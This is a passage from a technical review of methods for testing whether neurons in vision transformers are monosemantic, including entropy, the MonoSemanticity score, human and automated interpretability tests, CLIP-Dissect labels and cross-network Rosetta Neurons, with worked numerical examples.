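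### Entropy on toy shapes

Entropy can summarise a neuron's preferences over any set of labels. If aᵢ is the share of label i among a neuron's top images, the entropy is

H = −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ

The value is low when a few labels account for most of the images and high when the labels are evenly spread.

In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) used entropy to find selective units in CLIP ViT-L/14, the image half of a model trained to match pictures with captions. They first tried CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but found the activations hard to analyse. They then made 500 simple images, each with one to five objects, using five shapes, six colours and five positions. For each unit, they took the 30 images that activated it most, counted how often each of the 16 features occurred, and computed the entropy of the counts. They ranked the units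 from lowest entropy to highest.

The units with the lowest entropy had clear preferences, but not always for one thing. Unit 563 in block 16 responded to circles, squares and the colour pink, but its activation was low across an image that showed only a triangle. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues take this as evidence that the unit represents several concepts at once. Low entropy alone is therefore not evidence that a neuron is monosemantic.

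The entropy values are also hard to interpret because the 16 features overlap. Every object has a shape, a colour and a position, so each object adds three counts. Suppose a unit responds only to red, and each of its top 30 images shows one red object, with shapes and positions evenly mixed. Red gets a third of the counts and each of the ten shapes and positions gets a fifteenth, so the entropy is 2.17 (using natural logarithms). A unit with no preference scores about 2.77, and one that responds only to red circles in the centre scores 1.10. The red unit's score is therefore closer to that of the unit with no preference than to that of the red-circle unit. Computing entropy separately for shape, colour and position would fix this, because the red unit would then have zero entropy for colour.

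The units with high entropy showed no clear pattern in their top images. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues caution that these units may still be meaningful. The features they prefer are probably rare or absent in the toy images. For example, a neuron for dog faces has nothing to respond to among pentagons, so its top 30 images are whichever shapes happened to activate it slightly more than the others. Entropy on a small set of labels can therefore support the claim that a neuron is selective but can't refute it.

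The study covered 24,576 units, 1,024 in each of 24 blocks. These are the outputs of the feed-forward module rather than its hidden units, so a unit that responds to both circles and squares might combine two hidden units, one for each shape.

### The MonoSemanticity score

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposed a score that needs no labels. It is computed from a large, varied collection of images in four steps.

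The first step passes every image through a separate, pretrained vision network, mainly DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. The network turns each image into an embedding, a vector that tends to point in a similar direction for similar images. The second step computes the similarity sₙₘ of each pair of images as the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated.

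The third step rescales the activations of the neuron under test so that its weakest response becomes 0 and its strongest becomes 1:

wₙ = (aₙ − min a) / (max a − min a)

The last step averages the similarities over all pairs of different images, weighting each pair by the product of its two rescaled activations:

MS = Σ wₙwₘsₙₘ / Σ wₙwₘ

A pair counts fully only when both of its images activate the neuron strongly. Pach and colleagues preferred this weighting to using a fixed number of top images because some neurons are far more specialised than others.

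An example with four images, A, B, C and D, shows how the score behaves. A and B have a similarity of 0.8, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.1. Neuron P has rescaled activations of (1, 1, 0, 0) on the four images. Neuron R has (1, 1, 0.5, 0), so it also responds weakly to C, which is unrelated to A and B.

| Pair | Similarity | Weight for P | Weight for R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
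| A and C | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B and C | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Each pair with D | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

For P, only the pair A and B has any weight, so the score is 0.80. For R, the weighted similarities sum to 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.9 and the weights sum to 2, so the score is 0.45. The more coherent neuron, P, correctly gets the higher score.

The formula printed in an earlier version of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights. With six pairs, P then scores 0.8/6 = 0.13 and R scores 0.9/6 = 0.15, which reverses their order. Dividing by the number of pairs gives a neuron a higher score for responding to more images, even unrelated ones.

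The published scores can't have come from the earlier formula, which divides the sum by the number of all pairs. One feature that responds to close-up pictures of koalas has a score of about 0.9. Only 50 of the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set are koalas, so about one pair in a million shows two koalas. Under the earlier formula, a feature that responds only to koalas would score less than 0.000001. Pach and colleagues evidently divided by the summed weights, as described in the final version. Anyone who uses their released code, or writes their own from the earlier version, should still check that P scores higher in the four-image example.

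For 50,000 images, the score involves about 1.25 billion pairs per neuron. *MonoLoss* (2026) gives a way to compute exactly the same quantity in a single pass through the images, with a speed-up of up to 1,200 times in evaluation. The reason this is possible is that a weighted sum of pairwise products can be written as the squared length of one vector. If eₙ is the embedding of image n scaled to length 1, then

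MS = (|Σ wₙeₙ|² − Σ wₙ²) / ((Σ wₙ)² − Σ wₙ²)

For neuron R, this gives (4.05 − 2.25) / (6.25 − 2.25) = 0.45, as before. The formula makes it practical to score every neuron in a ViT instead of only a sample of them. *MonoLoss* also uses the score as a training signal, so the score is not independent evidence about any network trained that way.

### How well the score agrees with people

Pach and colleagues tested the score with 1,000 questions on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each question showed two grids, each containing the 16 images that most activated one neuron, with the text "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" Three people answered each question, and the majority answer was used. In total, 71 people took part.

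People chose the neuron with the higher score in 82.8% of cases, a figure that assumes the gaps between the two scores are spread evenly from 0 to 0.9. Agreement rose with the size of the gap, from 56.6% for gaps below 0.1 to 100% for gaps between 0.8 and 0.9. (The earlier version gives 79.0% overall, rising from 55.7% to 93.5%, although the more detailed results in its own appendix match the later numbers.)

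The result supports the score when two neurons' scores are far apart, but gives much less support when they are close. In the group with the narrowest gaps, agreement was 56.6% over only 126 pairs. Guessing would give 50% on average, but with so few pairs it would often land four or five percentage points away, so 56.6% is hard to tell apart from chance. Each question was also only about which of two neurons was more focused, so agreement doesn't establish any score above which a neuron counts as monosemantic.

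The appendix to the earlier version compares the score with a label-based measure that takes relatedness into account. Pach and colleagues used iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of species, and trained an autoencoder whose features fall into five nested groups. For each feature they took the 16 top images, found the lowest branch of the species tree that each pair of images shares, and averaged the depths of these branches. Two species in one family therefore count as more alike than a bird and a mushroom. From the smallest group of features to the last, the average depth rose from 3.33 to 4.06 and the average MonoSemanticity score rose from 0.06 to 0.24. The two measures broadly agree, although the average depth was only 2.92 for the second group. Unlike the class selectivity index, this measure would also separate the collie and border collie neuron from the collie and fire engine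 neuron. It could be applied to ImageNet too, since its classes also come from a hierarchy.

### Why the original units all score 0.01

Pach and colleagues used the score to compare the units of CLIP ViT-L with the features that sparse autoencoders learned from the same layers. The best original unit scored 0.01 in every layer they examined. The best learned feature scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer, the type of autoencoder and its width. The table gives the results for one of the two types of autoencoder, with the averages from the earlier version. "Same width" means an autoencoder with as many features as the layer has original units.

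| Layer | Best original unit | Best feature, same width | Best feature, 64 times as wide | Average original unit | Average feature, same width | Average feature, 64 times as wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.0135 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 17 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.0135 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 22 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.0135 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 23 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.0135 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
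| Last | 0.01 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.0135 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

The original units in this table are coordinates of the class token as it passes between blocks or, in the last row, of the model's output vector. They aren't feed-forward neurons, so the table contains no information about knowledge neurons and isn't evidence that a ViT's neurons are polysemantic. *IRIS* (2026), a study of how ViT units respond to the orientation of their visual input, rightly treats token coordinates, feed-forward neurons and autoencoder features as separate kinds of unit.

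The score probably doesn't contain much information about the coordinates either. Their average score is 0.0135 in all five layers, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004. If the units differed in coherence, their scores should vary more than that. When Pach and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with a smaller CLIP model as the second network, the average rose to 0.48, and it was also 0.48 for the units of SigLIP, a different vision model. So the score of an original unit depends on the network that measures similarity and hardly at all on the unit. Most likely, 0.0135 and 0.48 are the average similarities between two random ImageNet images according to DINOv2 and CLIP.

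The rescaling step explains how this can happen. A coordinate of a token can be positive or negative, and if its values over 50,000 images are roughly bell-shaped, they span about eight standard deviations. Rescaling then gives the average image a weight of 0.5, and gives an image three standard deviations above average, among the strongest 70 or so, a weight of about 0.875. Because the top images are very few and each counts less than twice as much as the average image, the score is close to the average over all pairs, whatever the top images show. Autoencoder features avoid this because they are exactly zero on most images.

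Feed-forward neurons could have the same problem, though less obviously. Suppose a coherent neuron has an activation of 6 on the 50 koala images in the validation set, which have a similarity of 0.8 to one another, and 0 on the other 49,950 images. If just one of those other images instead gives GELU's minimum of −0.17, rescaling turns every 0 into 0.17/6.17, or about 0.028. The other images then have a combined weight of about 1,376, compared with 50 for the koalas, and the neuron scores 0.014 (this calculation isn't in the paper). If the tester sets negative activations to zero first, the neuron scores 0.80. Anyone who applies the score to feed-forward neurons should take this step and be suspicious if all the neurons in a layer have nearly the same score.

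The best scores of the learned features also need careful interpretation, because each is the highest among many features. An autoencoder 64 times as wide as layer 11 has 65,536 features, and some may fire on only two or three images. If those images are near-duplicates, the score is close to 1.00, and if they are unrelated, it can fall below zero, as it does for the worst features in the widest autoencoders. The average feature in layer 11 scores only 0.03. Reporting how many images account for most of a neuron's weight would show which scores are based on only a few images.

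Some of the difference between units and features is still likely to be real. In the last layer, about 90% of the features from an autoencoder of the same width scored higher than the original units. But the score depends heavily on how sparse the features are. The mean was 0.37 for autoencoders that allowed an average of one active feature per image, and 0.07 for those that allowed 50. Sparser features may be more coherent, but they also leave more images with a weight of zero, and the score by itself doesn't separate the two effects.

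### Using only the top images

*DUNE* (2026) excludes images that don't activate a unit by computing the same kind of weighted average similarity over only the 100 images that activate it most. Applying the calculation above to the koala neuron's top 100 images would give about 0.76, even without setting negative activations to zero. *DUNE* also measures similarity in the network's own representation, at the position where the unit responds most. This avoids a mismatch between two networks, but a neuron's activation is computed from that same representation, so its top images may be close together there partly by construction.

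*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* notes that looking only at top images may miss concepts that activate a neuron only moderately. For example, a neuron whose 100 strongest images all show dogs may also respond to cakes at half that strength. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) reports that judges find fewer neurons monosemantic as the number of top images they see per neuron rises from 2 to 50. It's best to fix this number in advance and to report the score over the whole collection alongside the score for the top images.

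Any score that compares images through a second network depends on that network as well as on the neuron. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) finds that the geometry of the embeddings can inflate the MonoSemanticity score and proposes an alternative based on the neuron's activations alone.

### Neurons with several concepts

An average similarity can hide that a neuron's images show several concepts. The earlier neuron's 20 top images are 10 dogs and 10 trucks. If two images of the same kind have a similarity of 0.8 and a dog and a truck have a similarity of 0.1, the average over all 190 pairs is (90 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.1)/190 = 0.43. A neuron for outdoor scenes gets the same score if every pair of its images has a similarity of 0.43, although only the outdoor-scene neuron groups related images.

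Grouping each neuron's images before scoring them separates these cases. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called SIEVE, which also names each group and checks the names.

SIEVE first looks for neurons with a clear preference. It divides the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations by their median and drops the neuron if the ratio is below a threshold, which Ji and colleagues set to 10. For the rest, it keeps the 20 images with the highest activations. The ratio works for neurons whose activations are usually positive, but it is meaningless for the many feed-forward neurons with a median at or just below zero. Testing them would need another measure, such as the share of images on which the neuron exceeds half its maximum. The neurons SIEVE drops should also count as failures in a coherence test, because a neuron without a preference doesn't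 group anything.

SIEVE then crops each image to the region where the neuron is most active, which removes much of the background, and computes a feature vector for each crop. It groups the crops by agglomerative clustering. This method starts with every crop in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. To decide where to stop, SIEVE uses the silhouette score. For one crop, let a be its average distance to the other members of its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. Its silhouette is

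s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score of a grouping is the average over all crops. For the dog and truck neuron, if distance is 1 minus similarity, a is 0.2 and b is 0.9 when the crops form two groups, so the score is 0.78. Splitting the dogs into two groups of five makes a and b equal for each dog, so the dogs' silhouettes drop to 0 and the average falls to 0.39. SIEVE would correctly stop at two groups. (The score needs at least two groups to be defined, so it can't by itself identify a neuron with only one.)

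Next, CLIP compares the crops in each group with a list of candidate concepts, and SIEVE keeps the two concepts that match best on average. A text-to-image generator produces new pictures of each concept, and SIEVE feeds them to the network under study. The activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the original images did. If the pictures were unrelated to the neuron, the rate should be about 1%.

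For one neuron in a ResNet-18, a convolutional network, SIEVE generated the descriptions "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". Their activation rates were 0.98 and 0.26, so Ji and colleagues accepted the first and rejected the second. This check is useful because both descriptions came from images that strongly activated the neuron, and a person looking at those images might have accepted either.

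On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, SIEVE's average activation rate was 86.29%, compared with 57.91% for CLIP-Dissect, the best of the earlier methods. But SIEVE discards every concept with a below-average rate and recomputes the average over the rest, which is bound to raise it. Without this verification step, the rate was 72.87%, which is a fairer figure to compare with methods that don't discard anything, although SIEVE's first step also drops some neurons. Removing only the clustering step gave 81.52%, so grouping the crops added about five points. This suggests that most neurons that survive the first step can be described reasonably well without splitting their images, at least in that network.

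The check also depends on the image generator. The activation rate was lower for a ResNet-18 trained on satellite pictures (75.45%) than for one trained on ordinary scenes (84.40%) because the generated images look different from real satellite pictures. A low rate can therefore mean that the concept is wrong or that the generator produced poor images of it.

A high activation rate shows that pictures of a concept are enough to activate the neuron, but the neuron may respond to much more. For example, a neuron that fires on any kind of fur will have a high activation rate for "curly dense coat". Generating pictures of similar things, such as smooth coats and woollen jumpers, would show how broad the neuron's concept is.

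Ji and colleagues also ran SIEVE on ViT-B/16 and found a neuron with two distinct descriptions. They studied the features just before the classifier, so their results don't cover the hidden units of the feed-forward modules, but the procedure would work on those units with a different first step. SIEVE doesn't score whether a neuron's concepts are related to each other, so a tester would also need to compare the average similarity between the neuron's image groups with that of random image pairs. In the example above, the dog and truck groups have a similarity of 0.1, the same as unrelated images. If the groups were dogs and cats with a similarity of 0.4, the neuron would have two concepts but still group related images.

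## Checking the scores with people, labels and held-out images

A high MonoSemanticity score means that a second network represents the images that activate a neuron similarly, but it doesn't establish that anyone could tell from those images what the neuron responds to. A more direct check is to show a judge some images that activate the neuron, then ask which of several new images will also activate it. The judge can be a person, a formula that compares images, or a language model that accepts images. If the judge does no better than guessing, it has found no usable pattern, whatever the neuron's other scores.

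### People as judges

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran this check on nine vision networks, two of them ViTs, with more than 1,900 paid participants. For each unit, participants saw the nine reference images that activated it most on one side of the screen and the nine that activated it least on the other. In the middle were two new query images, one with a very high activation and one with a very low one. Participants picked the query they thought activated the unit more. A unit's interpretability score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 0.5 on average.

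Zimmermann and colleagues chose 84 units from each network by repeatedly picking a random layer and then a random unit within it, so their results describe typical units rather than hand-picked ones. In the ViTs, they sampled only the feed-forward layers. Thirty people judged each unit. With so few answers, the measured score of a unit whose true score is 0.8 will often be off by seven percentage points, so the scores are much more reliable for whole networks than for single units.

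All nine networks scored about 0.8 when the references were photographs. The ViTs and ConvNeXt, another recent design, scored lower than GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the study. However, most differences between networks were not statistically significant. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets led to higher scores.

People can therefore usually recognise a strongly activating image for a typical feed-forward unit in a ViT. This doesn't show that the unit is coherent, because the task measures how predictable a unit is, and polysemantic units can be predictable. Suppose a unit's nine top reference images are five dogs and four trucks. A participant choosing between a truck and a lake will pick the truck, so the unit scores high although it responds to two unrelated things. A unit that responds to dark backgrounds would also score high.

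The task is also easy because the two queries come from opposite ends of the unit's activation range. Zimmermann and colleagues report that interpretability "breaks down dramatically" when the queries have less extreme activations.

If the test is repeated on feed-forward neurons, the nine images with the lowest activations are not the ones least like the neuron's key. GELU's output is lowest at an input of about −0.75 and returns almost to zero for strongly negative inputs. Choosing the low references by their input to GELU avoids this problem.

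### A formula as judge

At 30 answers per neuron, testing all 36,864 feed-forward neurons of a ViT-Base would take about 1.1 million answers. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel introduced an automated version, the Mechanistic Interpretability Score. It keeps the references and queries but replaces the participant with a measure of how similar two images are. In simplified form, each query gets a preference:

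preference = average similarity to the high references − average similarity to the low references

The formula "chooses" the query with the higher preference, and the neuron's score rises when these choices are correct.

The dog and truck neuron also passes this test. Suppose, as before, that similarity is 0.8 within a kind and 0.1 otherwise. For a neuron that responds only to dogs, a dog query has a preference of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and an unrelated query has 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. If half the high references are dogs and half are trucks, the dog query's preference is 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35. This is still above the unrelated query's 0, so the choice is correct for both neurons, but the gap is half as large for the dog and truck neuron. A tester should report the gap as well as the share of correct choices.

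Zhou and Klindt (2026) used the score to test a theoretical prediction in *Complete or Sparse*. They prove that, under certain conditions, a classifier's best solution has each neuron encode exactly one of the hidden variables that generate the data. The conditions include that activations are not negative, that the network keeps them small, and that there are exactly as many neurons as variables. If two networks trained on similar data both come close to this solution, a neuron that cleanly encodes one variable in the first should have a counterpart in the second.

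They tested this on four vision networks, including ViT-B/16 and a small DINOv2 ViT, with the ImageNet validation set. For each unit, they computed the interpretability score and the highest absolute correlation with any unit in another network. These two measures were positively correlated in all twelve ordered pairs of networks. The relationship was weaker in language models, and in recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques it was positive but not statistically significant (r = 0.158 and 0.135).

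Twelve out of twelve is weaker evidence than it may seem, because all the pairs come from the same four networks and each pair counts twice, once in each direction. A positive correlation also doesn't show how many ViT units score well.

The ViT units in this study were the coordinates of the class token (768 in one network and 384 in the other), so the result doesn't cover feed-forward neurons. Feed-forward neurons might fit the theory better, because GELU keeps their activations almost entirely non-negative, while token coordinates can be negative. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. In a simulation with five variables and five neurons, a network that allowed negative activations recovered the individual variables almost as well as one that didn't (0.968 against 0.994, where 1 is perfect), as long as training penalised large weights.

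### Words as labels

Unlike prediction tests, labelling methods describe what a neuron responds to, so they can be used to count how many concepts a layer covers. One of the earliest, Network Dissection (2017), compared the regions of an image where a unit was active with objects, parts and textures that people had outlined and named. It could therefore find only concepts that someone had already outlined.

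CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng introduced in 2023, needs no outlines. It takes any collection of images and a list of words, and uses CLIP to estimate how well each word fits each image. For each neuron, it then looks for the word that fits the neuron's top images unusually well. The score of word c is

score(c) = log E[p(c | B)] − λ log p(c)

where B is the set of top images and p(c) is how well the word fits images in general. The first term adds up, over the images, log(1 + p(D ∈ B)(p(c | D) − 1)), where p(D ∈ B) is the probability that image D belongs to the top set. An image that certainly doesn't belong contributes log 1 = 0. The second term penalises words that fit almost everything.

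For example, suppose a neuron has two top images, both certain to belong to B. "Animal" fits each with probability 0.5, and "koala" fits them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3. Multiplying gives 0.25 for "animal" and 0.12 for "koala", so "animal" fits better. But if "animal" has a probability of 0.25 across all images and "koala" only 0.01, then with λ = 1 "animal" scores log(0.25/0.25) = 0 and "koala" scores log(0.12/0.01) ≈ 2.5, so the neuron gets the label "koala".

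CLIP-Dissect gives every neuron a best-matching word, even if the neuron's top images have nothing in common, so researchers need the score to decide which labels to keep. In a user study, Oikarinen and Weng found that about 55–80% of the descriptions fitted and that about 20–30% of the neurons had no simple label. They suggested ignoring labels that score below 0.16.

### Labels layer by layer

In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) applied CLIP-Dissect to every block of four ViTs with the same architecture but different training: DINOv2, CLIP, a masked autoencoder and a network trained on labels. They used 113,305 images, with the 20,000 most common English words as candidate labels. They kept only the labels that scored above their layer's average, which left 309 to 331 of the 768 units per layer, depending on the network.

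The first layers covered fewer than 100 different concepts and the last layers about twice as many. Many early units shared a label. In the first layer of the supervised ViT, for example, 19 units were labelled "green". Most labels in late layers appeared only once or twice. Colours were the largest category in the first layer and had almost vanished by the last. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, and accounted for almost half of the labelled units in the masked autoencoder's middle layers. Objects, animals and plants dominated the late layers. In CLIP, about a quarter of the labelled units in late layers were labelled with activities such as fishing, perhaps because captions often mention them.

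The complexity of the images followed a similar pattern. Dorszewski and colleagues ran each unit's top five images through a network that predicts how complex people will find a picture. Predicted complexity rose from layer to layer in three of the ViTs. In DINOv2 it peaked in the middle layers, dipped, and rose again at the end.

They also fine-tuned three of the ViTs on photographs of 200 bird species and on images of eight kinds of blood cell. Both sets of fine-tuned models covered fewer concepts than the originals. After training on blood cells, more units had labels for colours and textures, and fewer had labels for objects, animals and plants. A neuron's label therefore applies to one trained network and may not hold after further training.

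In the first layers, about 320 labelled units per layer share fewer than 100 distinct labels, so each label covers more than three units on average, compared with about 1.6 in the last layers. Neurons that all respond to green are coherent but not distinct, so the early layers resemble the network of four dog neurons. The late layers come closer to one concept per unit, but the count of distinct labels may make them look closer than they are, because "puppy" and "dog" would count as two concepts and a neuron that responds to both dogs and trucks gets only one label.

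Dorszewski and colleagues overstate what their threshold shows when they say it makes certain that the models learned the concepts they analyse. A threshold set at the layer's own average lets a substantial share of units through in almost any network, including an untrained one. They acknowledge that the threshold hides differences in interpretability between layers. The user study gives the labels some independent support, because the average threshold in three of the four networks was 0.17, close to the 0.16 from the study. DINOv2's average was higher, at 0.21, so its labels probably fit better.

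The units in this study are also outputs of the feed-forward module, so a clear label for one of them doesn't show that any hidden neuron has one. The more recent labelling method *LINE* (2026) doesn't label hidden neurons either, but the outputs of an encoder layer in ViT-B/16 and a normalisation layer in DINOv3.

### Checking that a label fits

Labels should be tested separately. One option is to classify images using the labelled neurons, as *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) does with a model of infant learning. If a neuron labelled "ball" is poor at identifying balls, the label is probably wrong. The paper concludes that some neurons don't match any human concept and that labelling can produce spurious labels.

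Another option is to measure how well the label agrees with the neuron's activations, but the choice of measure matters. In 2025, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng published a framework for checking such measures, with two sanity tests that corrupt the labels. One test removes the label from images it fits, and the other adds it to images it doesn't fit. A useful measure should give a lower score in both cases.

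Suppose a neuron is active on exactly the 100 dog pictures in a collection, and its label is "dog". The table shows how three measures change when the image labels are wrong. The overlap is the number of images that activate the neuron and are labelled "dog", divided by the number that meet at least one of those conditions.

| Images labelled "dog" | Share of active images with the label | Share of labelled images that are active | Overlap |
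|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 dogs | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Only 50 of the dogs | 50% | 100% | 0.5 |
| The 100 dogs and 100 other images | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

A label that is too broad, such as "animal" for a neuron that responds to all dogs, still gets 100% on the first measure, and one that is too narrow, such as "collie", still gets 100% on the second. Only the overlap detects both errors. SIEVE's activation rate works like the second measure, so it also misses labels that are too narrow.

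### Neurons that recur in different networks

The tests so far examine what a given neuron responds to. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, by Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), instead identifies neurons that appear again in a separately trained network, which it calls Rosetta Neurons. If two networks trained in different ways both end up with a neuron for wheels, that neuron is probably not an accident of one training run. Rosetta Neurons are hidden units of the feed-forward module, so the paper's results apply directly to the neurons in the clustering claim.

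The method takes two networks, usually one that recognises images and one that generates them. The generator produces 50,000 images, spread evenly over the ImageNet classes, and the other network then processes them. For every pair of neurons, one from each network, the method computes the correlation between their activations across all images and patch positions. It leaves out class tokens and resamples the patch grids when their sizes differ. Two neurons match only if each correlates more strongly with the other than with any other neuron in the other's network.

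This rule has no minimum correlation, and it always finds at least one match, since the two neurons in the most strongly correlated pair must be each other's closest counterparts. The number of matches therefore means little without controls, and Dravid and colleagues ran two. In untrained networks, the method found only a marginal number of matches, with no consistent trend as the networks got larger. In the second control, they shuffled the positions of one trained network's activations, so that the method compared responses to different inputs. Each neuron kept the same set of activation values, but the number of matches dropped to between about 20 and 100, again with no systematic trend. So the matches in trained networks depend on shared responses to the same images.

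The vision networks ranged from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters, or 40,000 to 600,000 neurons. The number of matched neurons grew as a power of the total, with exponents between about 0.5 and 0.7. The 15-fold increase in neurons across this range therefore brought only about 4 to 7 times as many matches, and the share of neurons that matched fell to between a quarter and a half of its original size. Language models with up to 30 billion parameters had exponents in the same range.

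The power-law fits have R² values of around 0.99, but each vision curve has only three to five points, and a straight line on logarithmic axes often fits so few points well. Size also isn't the only thing that varies along the curves, because the three smallest sizes use one family of generators and the larger ones use two others. The fall in the matched share is more certain than the exact exponents. It also holds under looser matching rules, except in DINOv3, where the number of matches doesn't rise steadily with size. Dravid and colleagues suspect this is because DINOv3's training keeps its intermediate representations close to those from earlier in training.

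Using generated images instead of real ones seems to make only a modest difference. Matching OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) with DINOv2 on generated images gave about 93% as many matches as on real images. The two sets of matches had an overlap of about 0.8, measured as in the table above.

### Why larger networks might have purer neurons

Dravid and colleagues explain the trend with a model in which features compete for a limited number of neurons. They rank features by importance and assume that the value of the feature at rank r is proportional to r^−β, with β greater than 1. They use s_r to measure how cleanly a single neuron represents that feature. The network gains r^−β × log(1 + s_r) from the feature, so each equal increase in s_r adds less than the last. The sum of all s_r can't exceed a limit proportional to the number of neurons, N.

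In the best allocation, a little more purity is worth the same for every feature that gets any. That means r^−β / (1 + s_r) is constant, which gives

s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features ranked above r₀, and 0 for the rest

Summing the budget gives r₀ proportional to N^(1/β). With β = 2, quadrupling the number of neurons doubles the number of features with nonzero purity. The most important features also become purer as N grows, while more minor features have to share neurons. The exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2. Because the importance curve is an assumption, the model is a possible explanation for the trend, not further evidence for it.

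The model predicts that matched neurons become more selective in larger networks while the others stay mixed. To test this, Dravid and colleagues gave the language model GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated a neuron, with maps of where it was active, and asked whether one visual feature explained them all. At each network size, they tested five groups of 100 matched neurons and five of 100 unmatched ones. In OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and the generators, the share judged monosemantic rose with size for matched neurons and fell for unmatched ones. The gap between matched and unmatched neurons stayed stable when they varied the number of images per neuron from 2 to 50.

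This is the best evidence so far that some feed-forward neurons in ViTs are coherent, and the method finds them without labels or an attribution score. But it also suggests that coherent neurons are a minority and make up a smaller share of larger ViTs, which weakens the claim that a typical neuron is coherent in those models. The matched neurons have not been tested as knowledge neurons, and they may not qualify, since a neuron can recur across networks without much effect on the predicted class.

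The verdicts also depend on what GPT-5.4 counts as one feature. It was told that a neuron can be monosemantic if it responds to the same low-level feature in different objects, such as stripes or glossy surfaces, even if that feature is hard to name. A neuron that fires on zebras and striped deckchairs would therefore pass. This is reasonable for monosemanticity, but the clustering claim is about images related in meaning, so some neurons that pass wouldn't support it. The unmatched neurons also came from random positions in the network, so if matched neurons are concentrated in certain layers, part of the gap between the two groups may be due to depth.

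### Can the language model predict new images?

Dravid and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5.4 understands the neurons it judges by having it predict which new images would activate them. In each of five runs, they took 100 random neurons from OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and gave GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron, with activation maps. They then gave it ten new images without maps, in random order. Five ranked 21st to 25th out of 50,000 by how strongly they activated the neuron, and five came at random from the half that activated it least.

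GPT-5.4 was correct for 79.2% of the images, where guessing gives 50%. Of the images it picked, 86.5% activated the neuron, and it found 69.8% of all the images that did. For an average neuron, it therefore missed about 1.5 of the five activating images and wrongly picked about 0.6 of the other five. The 79.2% isn't comparable with the score of about 0.8 that people got in the 2023 study, because people chose between two images and GPT-5.4 classified ten.

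The test shows that GPT-5.4 can extract a usable pattern from the top images of a typical neuron in this ViT, but it doesn't directly validate the verdicts about monosemanticity. GPT-5.4 could correctly judge the dog and truck neuron polysemantic and still predict its responses perfectly by picking every dog and every truck. Comparing prediction accuracy between neurons judged monosemantic and those judged polysemantic wouldn't validate the verdicts either. A better test would be to have GPT-5.4 predict responses from a one-sentence description of a single feature, without the 20 images.

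### The weaker activations

In all these tests, the judge sees only a tiny part of what a neuron does. In the GPT-5.4 test, the activating images come from the top 0.05% of the collection and the others from the bottom half, so the judge never has to make predictions about the images in between.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on each of 50 koala images and 1 on each of 5,000 assorted other images. Its top 25 images are all koalas, so a judge who answers "koala" gets a perfect score. But the koalas account for only 300 of the neuron's total activation of 5,300, or about 6%. The neuron adds to the token in proportion to its activation, so "koala" correctly explains its strongest activations but leaves out most of what it contributes across the collection.

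People's scores drop with less extreme queries, which suggests that this is a real problem. Dravid and colleagues tested much further down the ranking, though in a language model. They ranked functions in a mixture of programming languages by the activation of a single matched neuron that seemed to respond to JavaScript, and kept the top functions until they had 16 million tokens, about as many as the JavaScript part contains. The selection agreed with the true JavaScript functions with an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1. An unmatched neuron that also fired on JavaScript scored only 0.09, barely above the 0.06 of a random selection, although both neurons could have passed as JavaScript neurons on their top examples.

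The same test would work for images. ImageNet has about 120 dog breeds, so its validation set contains about 6,000 dogs. A tester could take the 6,000 images that most activate a supposed dog neuron and count how many show dogs. For neurons without an obvious label, the judge could predict images from several activation bands, such as the top 0.1%, the next 1%, the next 10% and the rest. Measuring accuracy separately for each band would show where it falls to chance and the explanation stops working.

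## Testing how neurons and image classes line up

Scoring or labelling neurons one at a time can test coherence, but testing distinctness and class overlap requires comparing many neurons across many classes. Both tests can use one table with a row for each neuron and a column for each class. Comparing rows tests distinctness and comparing columns tests class overlap, as in the miniature network of dogs, cats, trucks and cakes. For ViT-Base and the ImageNet classes, the table has 36,864 rows and 1,000 columns.

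The answer depends on what the tester puts in each cell of the table of neurons and classes. A cell can hold the neuron's average activation on images of the class, the amount by which the neuron's output weights raise the class's score, or the number of images of the class for which an attribution method selects the neuron. Vilas and colleagues used output weights and Wang and colleagues used selections, so their tables may not agree.

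### Which classes a neuron promotes

Before multiplying the value vectors by the class matrix E, Vilas and colleagues scaled every value vector and every row of E to length 1:

P = E W_outᵀ

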